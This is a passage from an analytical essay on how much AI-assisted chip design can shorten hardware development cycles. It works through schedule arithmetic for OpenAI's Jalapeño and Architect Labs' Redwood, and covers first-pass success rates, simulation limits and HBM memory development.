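The start-up Architect Labs makes the bolder claim that AI designed its Redwood accelerator in less than two weeks from a specification by two human architects. Redwood runs models with more than a billion parameters, but only on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire to imitate other circuits. Architect Labs has not had Redwood manufactured, and its claim of 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia module is a projection. Redwood already fulfills Chen and colleagues' hope of reaching a "prototype" in weeks if an FPGA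 version counts as one, but manufacturing a finished chip takes longer than that by itself.

### How much faster design shortens the whole cycle

If design takes $D$ months, everything else takes $R$ months and AI makes design $s$ times as fast, the total is

$$T = \frac{D}{s} + R.$$

Suppose a chip takes three years, half of it for design. The 18 months for design match the lower end of Ho's usual range. If AI makes design ten times as fast,

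$$T = \frac{18}{10} + 18 = 19.8\ \text{months}.$$

The cycle is 1.8 times as fast, and even instant design could only double its speed.

Jalapeño's schedule leaves less to gain. The dates below come from Shan and colleagues, Infobae and OpenAI, and the last two stages are plans.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, architecture and design | Mid-2024 to November 2025 | 16 |
| Making the first chips | November 2025 to May 2026 | 6 |
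| Testing, software and first deployment | May to December 2026 | 7 |
| Increasing production | 2027 | 12 |

Making the first stage ten times as fast would cut the total from 41 months to about 27. If the nine months from first code to tape-out had taken 18 to 24 instead, the whole project would have taken 50 to 56 months. Compared with that, the faster design work shortened the project by only 18 to 27%, even if AI accounts for all the time saved.

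A shorter cycle doesn't necessarily make chips improve faster each year, either. Companies work on several generations at once, and OpenAI was already developing its second and third chips before it had deployed the first. If a company releases a chip every year and AI cuts the time to develop each one from 36 months to 20, customers get every chip 16 months earlier, but the releases are still a year apart. With computing per dollar growing 49% a year, the 16-month head start is a one-time gain of about 1.7 times.

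To raise the yearly rate of improvement, AI has to make each generation better or make more frequent generations worthwhile. Ho doubts that OpenAI will repeat its fast schedule for consecutive generations, because manufacturing and memory technology would not have advanced enough in between. He sees no point in replacing a fleet of chips for a 2% gain.

### What could shorten the rest

Avoiding mistakes could save more time than designing faster. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* reports a 2026 survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group in which 5% of respondents said their chip worked as intended the first time, down from 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster, who leads the research, warns against blaming a single cause. If a failed first version adds six months in the factory, the time Jalapeño's first chips took, raising the success rate from 5% to 50% would save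 an average of 2.7 months per project. Some corrections change only a few layers of the chip and take less time.

Better simulation helps with this and lets programmers start before the chips arrive. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI's simulator predicts Jalapeño's speed to within 5%, which is accurate enough to reject most bad kernels. Designers also rely on established software to check timing and electrical interference before tape-out, and Ho says there is no real alternative yet.

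Physical tests remain necessary because a simulator checks the design, while a factory can introduce a different defect into each chip. Chen and colleagues warn of chips that occasionally produce wrong answers without any sign of failure. If one chip in 10,000 has such a fault, a test of 100 chips has about a 1% chance of including a bad one, so engineers have to make and run many chips to find problems this rare. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that simulators lag behind the complexity of real systems.

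Memory depends even more on manufacturing. Suppose a new kind of HBM needs eight rounds of experiments before production, and each takes three months because wafers have to pass through the factory before anyone can test them, so development takes two years. A superintelligence couldn't speed up the wafers just by thinking, but if it chose better experiments and needed only four rounds, development would take one year. These numbers are invented, but they show why Dettmers's claim is too strong. It would hold only if people already chose nearly the best experiments, or if most rounds were tests that nobody could safely skip.

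Memory makers could test his claim by using their own records to compare how long HBM generations developed with and without extensive help from AI took to go from first samples to volume production. If the AI-assisted generations took much less time and had no more defective stacks, that would be strong evidence against his claim.
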